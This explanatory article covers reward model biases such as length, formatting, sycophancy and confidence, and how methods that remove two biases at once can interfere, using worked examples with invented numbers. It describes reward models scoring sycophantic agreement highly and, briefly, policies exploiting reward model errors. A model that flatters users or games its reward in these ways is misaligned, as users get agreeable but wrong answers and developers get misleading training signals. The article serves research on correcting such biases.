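# Interference between simultaneous debiasing objectives in reward model training

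## What are reward model biases, and how are they penalised?

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. But reward models make systematic mistakes. Many give higher scores to answers that are long, use bullet points, agree with the user or sound confident, even when those features don't make the answer better. Researchers have found ways to train or edit such biases away, usually one at a time. Most reward models have several, though, and a developer who corrects two together may find that the corrections interfere with each other, or that the reward model becomes less accurate in other areas, such as safety or reasoning.

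### From preference pairs to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user who clicked on one of two replies, or another AI model. As Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other in the judge's view. Some annotators grade their preference on an eight-step scale, but developers generally reduce this to a win or loss before training.

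Most reward models turn these wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and let y_w be the winner of a pair and y_l the loser. The predicted probability that y_w wins is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

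L_preference = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the winner scores 2 and the loser scores 1, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Any feature that tends to separate winners from losers will therefore lower the loss, and the reward model can learn it whether or not it relates to quality. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) attributes biases to the fact that a label shows which answer won but not why. In its experiment, the researchers fitted a reward model to preferences that Google's Gemma model had produced under guidance from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy.

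### Two uses of the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model, which they call the policy, to write answers that score well. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *ODIN* that the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting into odd answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

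The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to long answers for their length alone. With β = 1, the odds of a long answer against an equally good short one rise by a factor of 1.6. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 148. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order, so two reward models that rank every pair the same way can produce different policies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

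Best-of-N needs no further training. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from an unchanged language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This also moves the output away from the original model, but not by much. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the KL divergence above by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore treats best-of-N as having a built-in KL penalty, unless N grows exponentially. A bias in the reward model can still decide which answer is kept. For example, the longest of 64 answers may score highest because of its length.

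RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. Other stages reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. According to Lambert, RLHF is used where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The main biases

Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the preference label without itself making the answer better. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models for several such features. Four ranked at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa language model.

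Length is the best-known bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One names three benefits in ten words, and the other takes forty-one words to name much the same three. Fein and colleagues measured the bias by pairing correct answers to school maths problems with incorrect ones. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise, which is about chance, and 83.7% of the time when a language model had padded it. The newer models erred in the other direction. One from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% on concise correct answers to 56.2% on padded ones, probably because its developers had curated the training data against verbosity.

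A reward model with formatting bias scores the same content higher when it appears as a numbered list or in bold type. The preference models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more structured of two answers in 89.5% of cases. Formatting is easy to count, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text.

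Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. For example, a user might ask a question and add "I think the answer is 12", and the reward model scores "12" above the correct answer. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, using only questions on which the model ranked the right answer first when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern. For each prompt containing a misconception, it compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and the agreeing answers earned more reward on average on a significant portion of the prompts.

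Reward models also tend to favour expressed confidence. "The answer is Paris" tends to outscore "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris". When Fein and colleagues put such a hedge in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy in scoring them above unhedged wrong answers dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average. In most of the tests, the models also scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, though a careful reader would prefer the hedged ones.

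When the prompt lists options, a reward model may be biased by answer position, for example by recognising the right answer more often as option A than as option D. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model on maths questions and 0.8 points for the strongest model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

The last bias in the study is for or against the writing style of particular models. For instance, a reward model may give higher scores to answers that sound like Alibaba's Qwen models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative.

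### Why length is not purely spurious

Annotators are often told to choose the more informative answer, and informative answers tend to be longer, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Length is therefore a rough sign of informativeness, which people do want.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. In one test, pasting the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate against the original fell below 50%. In another, asking for more detail raised the win rate. The judge in the main experiments was also GPT-4,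 so its preference for detail may partly be the bias under study. The pasting result is harder to attribute to that bias, because a judge that simply rewarded length would have favoured the tripled answer.

People's preference for lists raises the same difficulty. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined training data in which human annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had structure. They conclude that a good reward model should favour structured answers about as often as people do, even if that is not half the time.

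Lamparth and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious only if the expected true quality of an answer stays the same when that feature changes while the prompt and all the other listed features stay fixed. Length may fail this test whenever the list omits something that goes with length, such as the amount of useful detail. A correction that pushes the influence of length to zero can then overcorrect, removing useful signal or even reversing the bias. For that reason, Fein and colleagues aim only to stop length from affecting the reward when correctness is the same.

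### Five ways to remove a bias

A debiasing objective is any loss term, constraint or edit meant to stop the reward from depending on one specific feature. The published methods fall into roughly five groups.

Some developers add a penalty term to the training loss. The penalty grows as the reward depends more on the feature. Early versions used the Pearson correlation between reward and length, which captures only linear relations. Li and colleagues instead use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, even when the relation is nonlinear. They estimate it with a small network that predicts the feature from the reward model's internal state, and they train the reward model to make that prediction fail.

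A separate output head can capture the bias. *ODIN* has two output heads on one shared network and trains the sum of their scores to fit the preference pairs. An extra loss term pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to have no correlation with it. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the other.

Recalibration corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. The crudest form subtracts a fixed amount per character, say 0.001, so a 1,000-character answer loses one point. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it, which takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also fits an explicit curve, using a lightweight model. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that true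 quality does not vary with length on average. If longer answers are somewhat better, the subtraction removes some credit for quality along with the bias.

It is also possible to edit the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues average the activations for verbose correct answers, do the same for concise ones, and take the difference as the "length direction" p, scaled to length 1. They then replace each activation vector h by

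h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. For several biases, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another, then removes them all. It requires no retraining but suits only biases that a few directions capture well.

The last family of methods changes the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues take pairs in which neither answer has the bias, have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and add the result to the training set as a new pair with the same winner. In these new pairs, the padded or flattering answer loses. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) instead weights existing pairs according to their measured effect on benchmark performance.

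### Two penalties at once, and what counts as interference

For two biases, the penalty approach leads to the loss

L = L_preference + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₁ might measure dependence on length and L₂ dependence on sycophancy. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each penalty counts relative to fitting the preferences, and a weight of zero switches its penalty off. The other families have similar settings, such as α in the formula for activations or the number of rewritten pairs in the data.

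To find out whether two objectives, A and B, interfere, a researcher needs four reward models: one with neither objective, one with A only, one with B only, and one with both. Everything else should stay the same, including the weight of each objective when it appears alone and when it appears with the other. The interaction is

score(both) − score(A) − score(B) + score(neither)

The interaction is zero when the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. Interference means that the combination does worse than that sum. The interaction is then negative if a higher score is better, and positive if a lower score is better, as with the remaining strength of a bias.

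An invented example shows why the model with neither objective cannot serve as the only point of comparison:

| Reward model | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 0 | 70% |
| A only | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0 | 75% |
| B only | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 1 | 74% |
| Both | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 | 76% |

All three corrected models beat the baseline, and the one with both objectives scores highest. But A alone adds 5 points and B alone adds 4, so together they would reach 79% if their gains added up. They reach only 76%, an interaction of 76 − 75 − 74 + 70 = −3 points. A developer who compared only the baseline and the model with both objectives would see a 6-point gain and miss the interference.

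The measure is less reliable near the top of a scale, where two gains cannot add up in full because no model can exceed 100%. Noise is a worse problem, because the formula combines the errors of four measured scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points, so the 3-point shortfall in the example could easily be chance.

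## Why would removing two biases differ from removing each alone?

Two corrections can interact because the features they target are often correlated. If long answers also tend to be flattering, a correction for length acts partly on flattery, and its effect depends on whether a second correction targets flattery directly. This follows from the algebra of the score, so it can happen even if the two penalties don't conflict in training and the policy doesn't drift. The worked examples use invented numbers, and all features are standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across answers.

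### Features unrelated to quality

Suppose a reward model's score is

r = aφ₁ + bφ₂ + wq

where φ₁ is length, φ₂ is sycophancy and q is the true quality of the answer. The coefficient a is the number of points the score gains when an answer becomes one standard deviation longer while its sycophancy and quality stay the same. Let ρ be the correlation between length and sycophancy, and suppose that quality is uncorrelated with both. The covariance of the reward with length is then

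a + ρb

The term a is the direct preference for length. The term ρb appears because longer answers tend to be more sycophantic and the model rewards sycophancy. A penalty on the correlation between reward and length drives the sum a + ρb to zero, rather than a alone. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is zero at a = −0.5. The reward model then subtracts half a point for each standard deviation of length and still adds a full point for each standard deviation of sycophancy. A test of the length correlation detects neither error because they cancel.

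Lowering b could also bring the sum to zero, but would fit the preferences less well. Suppose the original model had a = b = 1, and squared distance from its scores stands in for the preference loss. The closest reward that is uncorrelated with length is the original minus 1.5φ₁, which leaves b at 1. A penalty of finite weight λ on the squared covariance subtracts 1.5φ₁ · λ/(1 + λ) instead. The length coefficient is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 2, and any larger weight overcorrects by making it negative. But at λ = 2 the covariance with length is still 0.5, so a developer who watched only the correlation would keep raising the weight.

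A second penalty, on the correlation with sycophancy, adds the condition ρa + b = 0. Unless the two features are perfectly correlated, both conditions hold only when a = b = 0.

| Penalties | a | b | Covariance with length | Covariance with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Length only | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sycophancy only | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

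In this example, joint debiasing helps if the remaining length bias is measured by the absolute value of a. The interaction is then 0 − 0.5 − 1 + 1 = −0.5, which is the opposite of interference because a lower score is better. If bias is instead measured by covariance with length, the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0.75 + 1.5 = +0.75. This looks like interference, but only because the length penalty alone had already brought the covariance to zero, so the second penalty could not improve on it. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure of bias before looking for interactions.

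If ρ is −0.5 instead, the length penalty stops at a = +0.5. Half the original length bias remains, but it is hidden because longer answers tend to be less sycophantic in this case.

### Features that carry information about quality

The corrections so far have not reduced quality. In the next case, the features are length and expressed confidence, whose correlations with quality are c₁ and c₂. We assume that confidence, like length, is partly informative, because confident answers are more often right.

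A reward that is uncorrelated with length cannot use the part of quality that length predicts. Even the best such reward captures only 1 − c₁² of the variance in quality. If the reward must be uncorrelated with both features, the share it loses is

R² = (c₁² + c₂² − 2ρc₁c₂) / (1 − ρ²)

This is the ordinary R² from a regression of quality on the two features. With c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.3, the loss is 0.16 from removing length alone and 0.09 from removing confidence alone, which add up to 0.25. The loss from removing both is 0.20 if ρ = 0.3 and 0.35 if ρ = −0.3.

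The sign of ρ matters because it determines how redundant the two features are. Their sum, φ₁ + φ₂, has a covariance of 0.7 with quality whatever ρ is, but its variance is 2 + 2ρ, so it correlates less with quality when ρ is positive. Its squared correlation with quality is 0.49/2.6 = 0.19 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.49/1.4 = 0.35 at ρ = −0.3. A reward that is uncorrelated with both features is also uncorrelated with their sum, so it loses more information about quality when ρ is negative.

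In general, the loss from removing both features exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone when ρ has the opposite sign to c₁c₂, or when it has the same sign but is larger in size than 2|c₁c₂|/(c₁² + c₂²). This threshold is 0.96 in the example. At that level the features are near-duplicates, and the small difference between them carries information of its own. If c₂ = 0, any correlation between the features is enough. With c₁ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the loss is 0.16 from removing length and 0.21 from removing both, because the second feature helps separate the informative part of length from the rest, even though it predicts nothing about quality on its own.

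A negative ρ is plausible for length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they hedge and elaborate. Nobody seems to have measured all three correlations on one set of preference data, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

The interaction might also be hard to see in accuracy on preference pairs, the usual benchmark score. Suppose all the quantities are normally distributed, and the labels are so noisy that a reward equal to true quality would match only 76% of them. At ρ = −0.3, the best reward uncorrelated with length matches 73.3%, the best uncorrelated with confidence 74.5%, and the best uncorrelated with both 69.9%. The interaction in the share of quality variance kept is 0.65 − 0.84 − 0.91 + 1 = −0.10. In accuracy it is only about 2 points, which measurement noise could easily hide.

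These figures are for a reward model that starts out perfect. A real one may give length far too much weight, and then a correction can raise accuracy even though it removes some signal.

### Zero correlation or zero coefficient

Both examples used corrections that remove a marginal correlation, which is the correlation between reward and a feature with nothing else held fixed. Correlation penalties do this, and subtracting a fitted curve of reward against length does much the same.

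The developer can instead remove a regression coefficient. Regressing the reward on all the listed features at once separates the direct effect a from the indirect effect ρb, and the developer subtracts only aφ₁. In the first example this leaves r = φ₂ + wq. The reward no longer depends on length when sycophancy is fixed, but its covariance with length is still 0.5 because sycophantic answers are longer.

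Lamparth and colleagues use this as their standard correction. They prove that, on the data used for the regression, subtracting a feature multiplied by its coefficient sets that coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. For a fixed reward, the coefficients don't interact, so two such corrections give the same result whether made jointly or one at a time, in either order.

Removing marginal correlations one after the other can leave a bias that depends on the order. With a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.5 again, removing the length correlation gives a = −0.5 and b = 1. Removing the sycophancy correlation from that reward then gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.25, which changes the covariance with length from zero to −0.375. Another round of both corrections brings it to about −0.09. Further rounds converge on a = b = 0, but a developer who applies each correction once ends up with a reward that penalizes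 length. If sycophancy goes first, the reward penalizes sycophancy instead. Lamparth and colleagues warn that sequential and joint corrections can also differ when the developer re-estimates the directions on the changed reward, or combines different kinds of correction, such as a fitted curve for length and a separate output head for content.

The choice between correlation and coefficient also changes the cost in quality. For the example with c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.3, the shares of quality variance lost are:

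| What the correction sets to zero | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Correlation with confidence | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Coefficient on length | 0.106 | 0.264 |
| Coefficient on confidence | 0.036 | 0.194 |
| Both features, by either method | 0.196 | 0.354 |

The last row is the same for both methods because both correlations are zero exactly when both coefficients are zero. But the interference reverses when the developer removes coefficients. At ρ = 0.3, the drops from removing each bias alone add up to about 0.14, less than the joint drop of 0.20. At ρ = −0.3, they add up to 0.46, more than the joint drop. In general, joint removal causes a larger drop than the sum under one method exactly when it causes a smaller one under the other. Two teams could therefore debias the same reward model for the same two features and disagree about whether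 the corrections interfere, only because they defined "one correction" differently.

Removing a feature's coefficient loses nothing if the feature is strictly spurious, meaning that it has no bearing on quality once the other features are fixed. In the example, confidence would meet that definition if ρ were 0.75, because its whole correlation of 0.3 with quality would come through length. Setting its coefficient to zero would then lose nothing, but setting its correlation to zero would still lose 0.09.

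The regression's weakness is that its coefficients depend on which features the developer includes. If the developer omits sycophancy, the regression attributes its influence to length, and the estimated length coefficient is again a + ρb. With only one feature, the two methods are identical, so a developer who corrects for length without measuring anything else is removing a marginal correlation.

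Either kind of correction can also change the spread of the scores, which in turn changes the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward has coefficients of 0.5 on length, 1 on the other bias and 1 on quality. Length has a correlation of −0.6 with the other bias and −0.4 with quality. Subtracting the length term raises the mean squared reward from 1.25 to 2, because length had been partly cancelling the other two terms. The spread grows by about a quarter, which has a similar effect to weakening the KL penalty.

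### How strongly real features overlap

Lamparth and colleagues examined how length and sycophancy were related in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. Another language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. After adjustment for model and prompt, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). In the unadjusted averages, endorsing answers were shorter for six of the eight models.

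This difference is in characters, but it can be converted roughly to ρ using the share of answers that were endorsing, 38.7%. If the standard deviation of length were 500 characters, which is a guess, ρ would be about −0.12. In the first worked example, a penalty on the length correlation would then leave a length coefficient of 0.12 instead of reversing it to −0.5. So the coupling is probably real but much weaker than the illustration assumes.

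The association between sycophancy and length also depends on how one measures sycophancy. As a second measure, the researchers asked each model in a separate query for a one-word verdict on the poster. These verdicts had no reliable association with length (a difference of −15.0 characters, with an interval from −30.3 to 0.3). This is less surprising given that the verdicts did not come from the answers whose length the researchers measured. The two measures agreed in only 72.1% of cases.

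Even the sign of ρ may vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that verbose and sycophantic exploits occupied nearly the same regions of a reward model's internal representation, which suggests a positive link, at least inside the reward model. But an endorsement of someone's behaviour can be brief, while a flattering answer to a factual question may come with a long justification. A developer would therefore need to estimate ρ on their own data.

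In reward models with several outputs, the outputs overlap much more strongly. ArmoRM, a public model built on Meta's Llama 3, has 19 heads labelled for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combines them into a single score. In an informal analysis of 1,600 answers from Anthropic's public preference data, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had rank correlations above 0.7 in absolute value, and the average over all pairs was 0.45. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, safety and honesty at 0.86, and complexity and verbosity at 0.77. If we treat 0.77 as a Pearson correlation, making the complexity score uncorrelated with verbosity would remove about 60% of its variance.

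The correlations reflect the data as well as the model. Correct answers usually are more helpful, so some of this overlap is desirable. The heads are also partly distinct. On 200 pairs of answers that differed clearly in verbosity but little in four other rated qualities, the verbosity head scored the more verbose answer higher 95% of the time.

Each head is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 activations. The weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the similarity between them explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations between heads. The covariance of two heads' scores is uᵀΣv, where u and v are their weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when u and v are perpendicular, because the activations are correlated. Fein and colleagues make several bias directions perpendicular before removing them from the activations. This prevents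 the edit from subtracting the same component twice, but it does not make the features uncorrelated.

Correlations can also be measured either across all answers or only among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and if those prompts also receive higher or lower rewards on average, this creates a pooled correlation that is little guide to how the model ranks competing answers. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the curve-fitting method of Huang and colleagues to five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one there.

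### Where the linear picture fails

Real reward models are not weighted sums of a few features. If the reward contains a term such as φ₁², which favours both very short and very long answers, it can depend strongly on length yet have zero correlation with it. The reward may also contain the product φ₁φ₂, which favours answers that are both long and sycophantic. If the features are normally distributed, this product is uncorrelated with either feature alone, so separate correlation penalties for length and sycophancy would not remove it.

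Nonlinearity also makes a coefficient depend on the answers used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues considered a reward with the length terms φ₁ + φ₁². The estimated coefficient was 1 on answers of average length, but −1.4 on a set whose average was 1.5 standard deviations shorter, because in that range the reward mostly falls as answers get longer. A developer who based the correction on the short set would add 1.4 points per standard deviation of length, which would increase the bias on answers of average length.

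One response is to require full independence from the feature instead of zero correlation. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt and its answer as the product of hidden factors, and train the reward model only on the factors statistically independent of a named attribute such as length. They prove that these factors can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, if changes in the attribute affect the remaining factors strongly enough. This stricter requirement deals with the φ₁² problem, but informativeness counts as spurious if it varies with length, so the reward model loses it. Requiring independence from a second attribute can only shrink the set of factors that remain.

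Ng and colleagues' second result covers cases where nobody has named the spurious attribute. They compare several annotators and keep only the factors that influence all of them. This isolates quality only if no spurious factor influences every annotator, which is doubtful given how widespread the preference for longer answers is.

Some features cannot vary independently even in principle. A ten-word answer has no room for twenty bullet points, so length limits the number of bullets. The coefficient on length is meant to measure the effect of length at a fixed bullet count, but many combinations of length and bullet count are impossible for short answers, so the regression has to extrapolate. Lamparth and colleagues note that the problem affects anything counted within an answer, including headers and exclamation marks. Ratings of the whole answer, such as whether it is sycophantic or how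 confident it sounds, largely avoid the problem.

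## Do the penalties pull against each other during training?

The algebra so far assumed that training finds the best reward for a given set of penalties. In practice, training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, and the gradient of each loss term pushes them in its own direction. These gradients can conflict for part of training even when some reward model would satisfy all the terms. A better optimiser might help in that case, but not when the goals themselves conflict, because then no reward model can meet them all.

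### Conflicting goals

A reward model is Pareto optimal if no other model does at least as well on every loss and better on at least one. These models form the Pareto front. For debiasing, the losses are L_preference, L₁ and L₂.

Two penalties for dependence on a feature don't conflict as goals, because a reward model that gives every answer the same score satisfies both. But that model is useless, so the conflict that matters is between the penalties and the preference loss. In the first worked example, with a = b = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a length penalty of weight 1, training stops at a length coefficient of 0.25. There the gradient of the preference loss with respect to (a, b) is (−1.5, −0.75) and that of the penalty is (1.5, 0.75). Because these are exact opposites, a small change in (a, b) either lowers one loss and raises the other or, to first order, changes neither. The conflict does no harm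 in this case, since lowering the preference loss would only restore a bias.

The usual way to choose a point on the front is to minimise a weighted sum such as L_preference + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. With positive weights, the minimum is always Pareto optimal. If the losses are also convex, or bowl-shaped, each point on the front minimises the sum for some set of weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that no algorithm can therefore beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence in the convex case. Neural networks are not convex, so whether another algorithm can do better for them has to be tested by experiment.

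Developers can check for conflicting objectives before training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scores the same answers with two reward models and counts how often they rank a pair in the same order. On dialogue, the two models systematically disagreed, and improving one objective usually worsened the other. On a summarisation task, they agreed about half the time, as unrelated scores would. The objectives barely conflicted there, and the Pareto front stayed short regardless of the training method.

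### Conflicting gradients

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Suppose the penalties are the squared covariances of the reward with length and with sycophancy, L₁ = (a + ρb)² and L₂ = (ρa + b)². At a = b = 1, their gradients are:

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.5 |
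|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, g₁ | (3, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Sycophancy penalty, g₂ | (1.5, 3) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Cosine | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The penalties help each other at ρ = 0.5 but conflict at ρ = −0.5. In the conflicting case, a step of size 0.2 against g₁ alone moves the coefficients to a = 0.8 and b = 1.1, which lowers the length penalty from 0.25 to 0.06 but raises the sycophancy penalty from 0.25 to 0.49. A step against g₁ + g₂ moves them to a = b = 0.9 and lowers both penalties to 0.20. Further steps against the sum lead to a = b = 0, where both penalties are zero, so the two goals are compatible even though their gradients conflict.

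Yu and colleagues agree that conflict does no harm on its own. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is highly curved. A step then reduces the dominant loss less, and increases the other loss more, than a linear estimate from the gradients would suggest. A large penalty weight can create this imbalance in gradient size. With λ₁ = 10 in the example, the combined gradient is (9.5, −4), and a small step against it increases the sycophancy penalty.

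Nobody seems to have measured gradient cosines between the debiasing terms of a reward model. Li and colleagues, who penalised length and sycophancy together, call the result "a controlled trade-off, not conflicting gradients", but they base this on benchmark scores and report no cosines. Final scores cannot show whether the gradients conflicted, since both penalties can fall even when they do, as in the example above, where the cosine was −0.8.

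### Changing the gradients

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each loss.
2. Compare each gradient with the others in random order. If g₁ conflicts with g₂, replace g₁ by g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²)g₂, which is perpendicular to g₂. Leave it alone if they don't conflict.
3. Add the adjusted gradients and take a step against the sum.

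With λ₁ = 10, the length gradient changes from (10, −5) to (6, 3) and the sycophancy gradient from (−0.5, 1) to (0.3, 0.6). A small step against their sum, (6.3, 3.6), lowers both penalties.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which also starts from separate gradients. MGDA finds non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible, then steps in the opposite direction to that average. If the shortest average has length zero, no direction lowers every loss, and the algorithm stops.

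In the example, MGDA gives the length gradient a weight of 1/13 and the sycophancy gradient 12/13. The combined gradient is about (0.31, 0.54), and the two weighted penalties fall at the same rate. But the weighted length penalty is 10 times the original, so the unweighted length penalty falls only a tenth as fast. A developer who raised λ₁ to remove length bias sooner would instead slow its removal. Implementations often rescale the gradients first, which changes this behaviour.

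Both methods weaken the developer's control over the final trade-off. Where a preference loss and a penalty have exactly opposite gradients, as they did at a length coefficient of 0.25, PCGrad's adjusted gradients are zero and MGDA finds an average of zero, so either method could stop there whatever weight the developer had chosen. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in real gradients to prevent this. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) makes the related criticism that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. Its alternative, CAGrad, starts from a weighted sum the developer has chosen and adjusts the step to help whichever loss would improve least.

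A developer could use a one-sided version of PCGrad to protect the preference loss from debiasing penalties. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses this approach to prioritise a robot's task over regularisers, which are added terms that discourage unwanted behaviour. When a regulariser's gradient conflicts with the task's gradient, the method adjusts only the regulariser's. In the length example, however, the penalty's gradient is exactly opposite to that of the preference loss, so the method would delete the whole penalty and the bias would remain.

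### Do these methods beat a weighted sum?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including one of more than 30 percentage points in a reinforcement learning setting. Two re-examinations in 2022 found much smaller gains. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with a plain sum of the losses, on image classification and reinforcement learning. With standard regularisation and stabilisation, none of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum. The researchers suggest that these methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques also do with less compute.

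Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into two languages at once, varying the weight on each language's loss to trace the Pareto front. Models trained with PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all fell on the front that weighted sums had already reached. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the extra computing power for a larger model instead improved translation into both languages.

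In the same study, a sparse search over learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as a change of random seed. A developer who trains four reward models at one shared learning rate could therefore mistake poor tuning for an interaction between the penalties.

The older debate concerned separate tasks, each with its own correct answers, so it may not fully apply to penalties that oppose a bias in the labels. More recent work applies the ideas to language models, but mostly to policies that must satisfy several human preferences at once. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses CAGrad to combine several preference losses without a reward model. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes weighted gradient sums as the common approach and warns that the gradient for user preferences can interfere with accuracy and completeness.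 For reward debiasing, a tuned weighted sum remains the natural baseline.

### Setting limits instead of weights

A penalty weight does not say how much bias will remain. The same λ might leave a length correlation of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.2 on another. A developer who needs a limit to hold for each bias can instead minimise L_preference subject to

C₁ ≤ ε₁ and C₂ ≤ ε₂

Here C₁ could be the absolute correlation between reward and length, with a limit ε₁ of 0.05, and C₂ the same for sycophancy. The Lagrangian method turns the limits into penalties whose weights, called multipliers, change during training. The reward model takes a gradient step on L_preference + λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂), and each multiplier then changes according to

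λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Cᵢ − εᵢ))

where η is a step size. If the length correlation is 0.25 and η is 0.5, λ₁ rises by 0.1. Once the correlation drops below 0.05, λ₁ starts to fall. If the sycophancy penalty later pushes the length correlation back over its limit, λ₁ rises again. Fixed weights cannot respond in this way.

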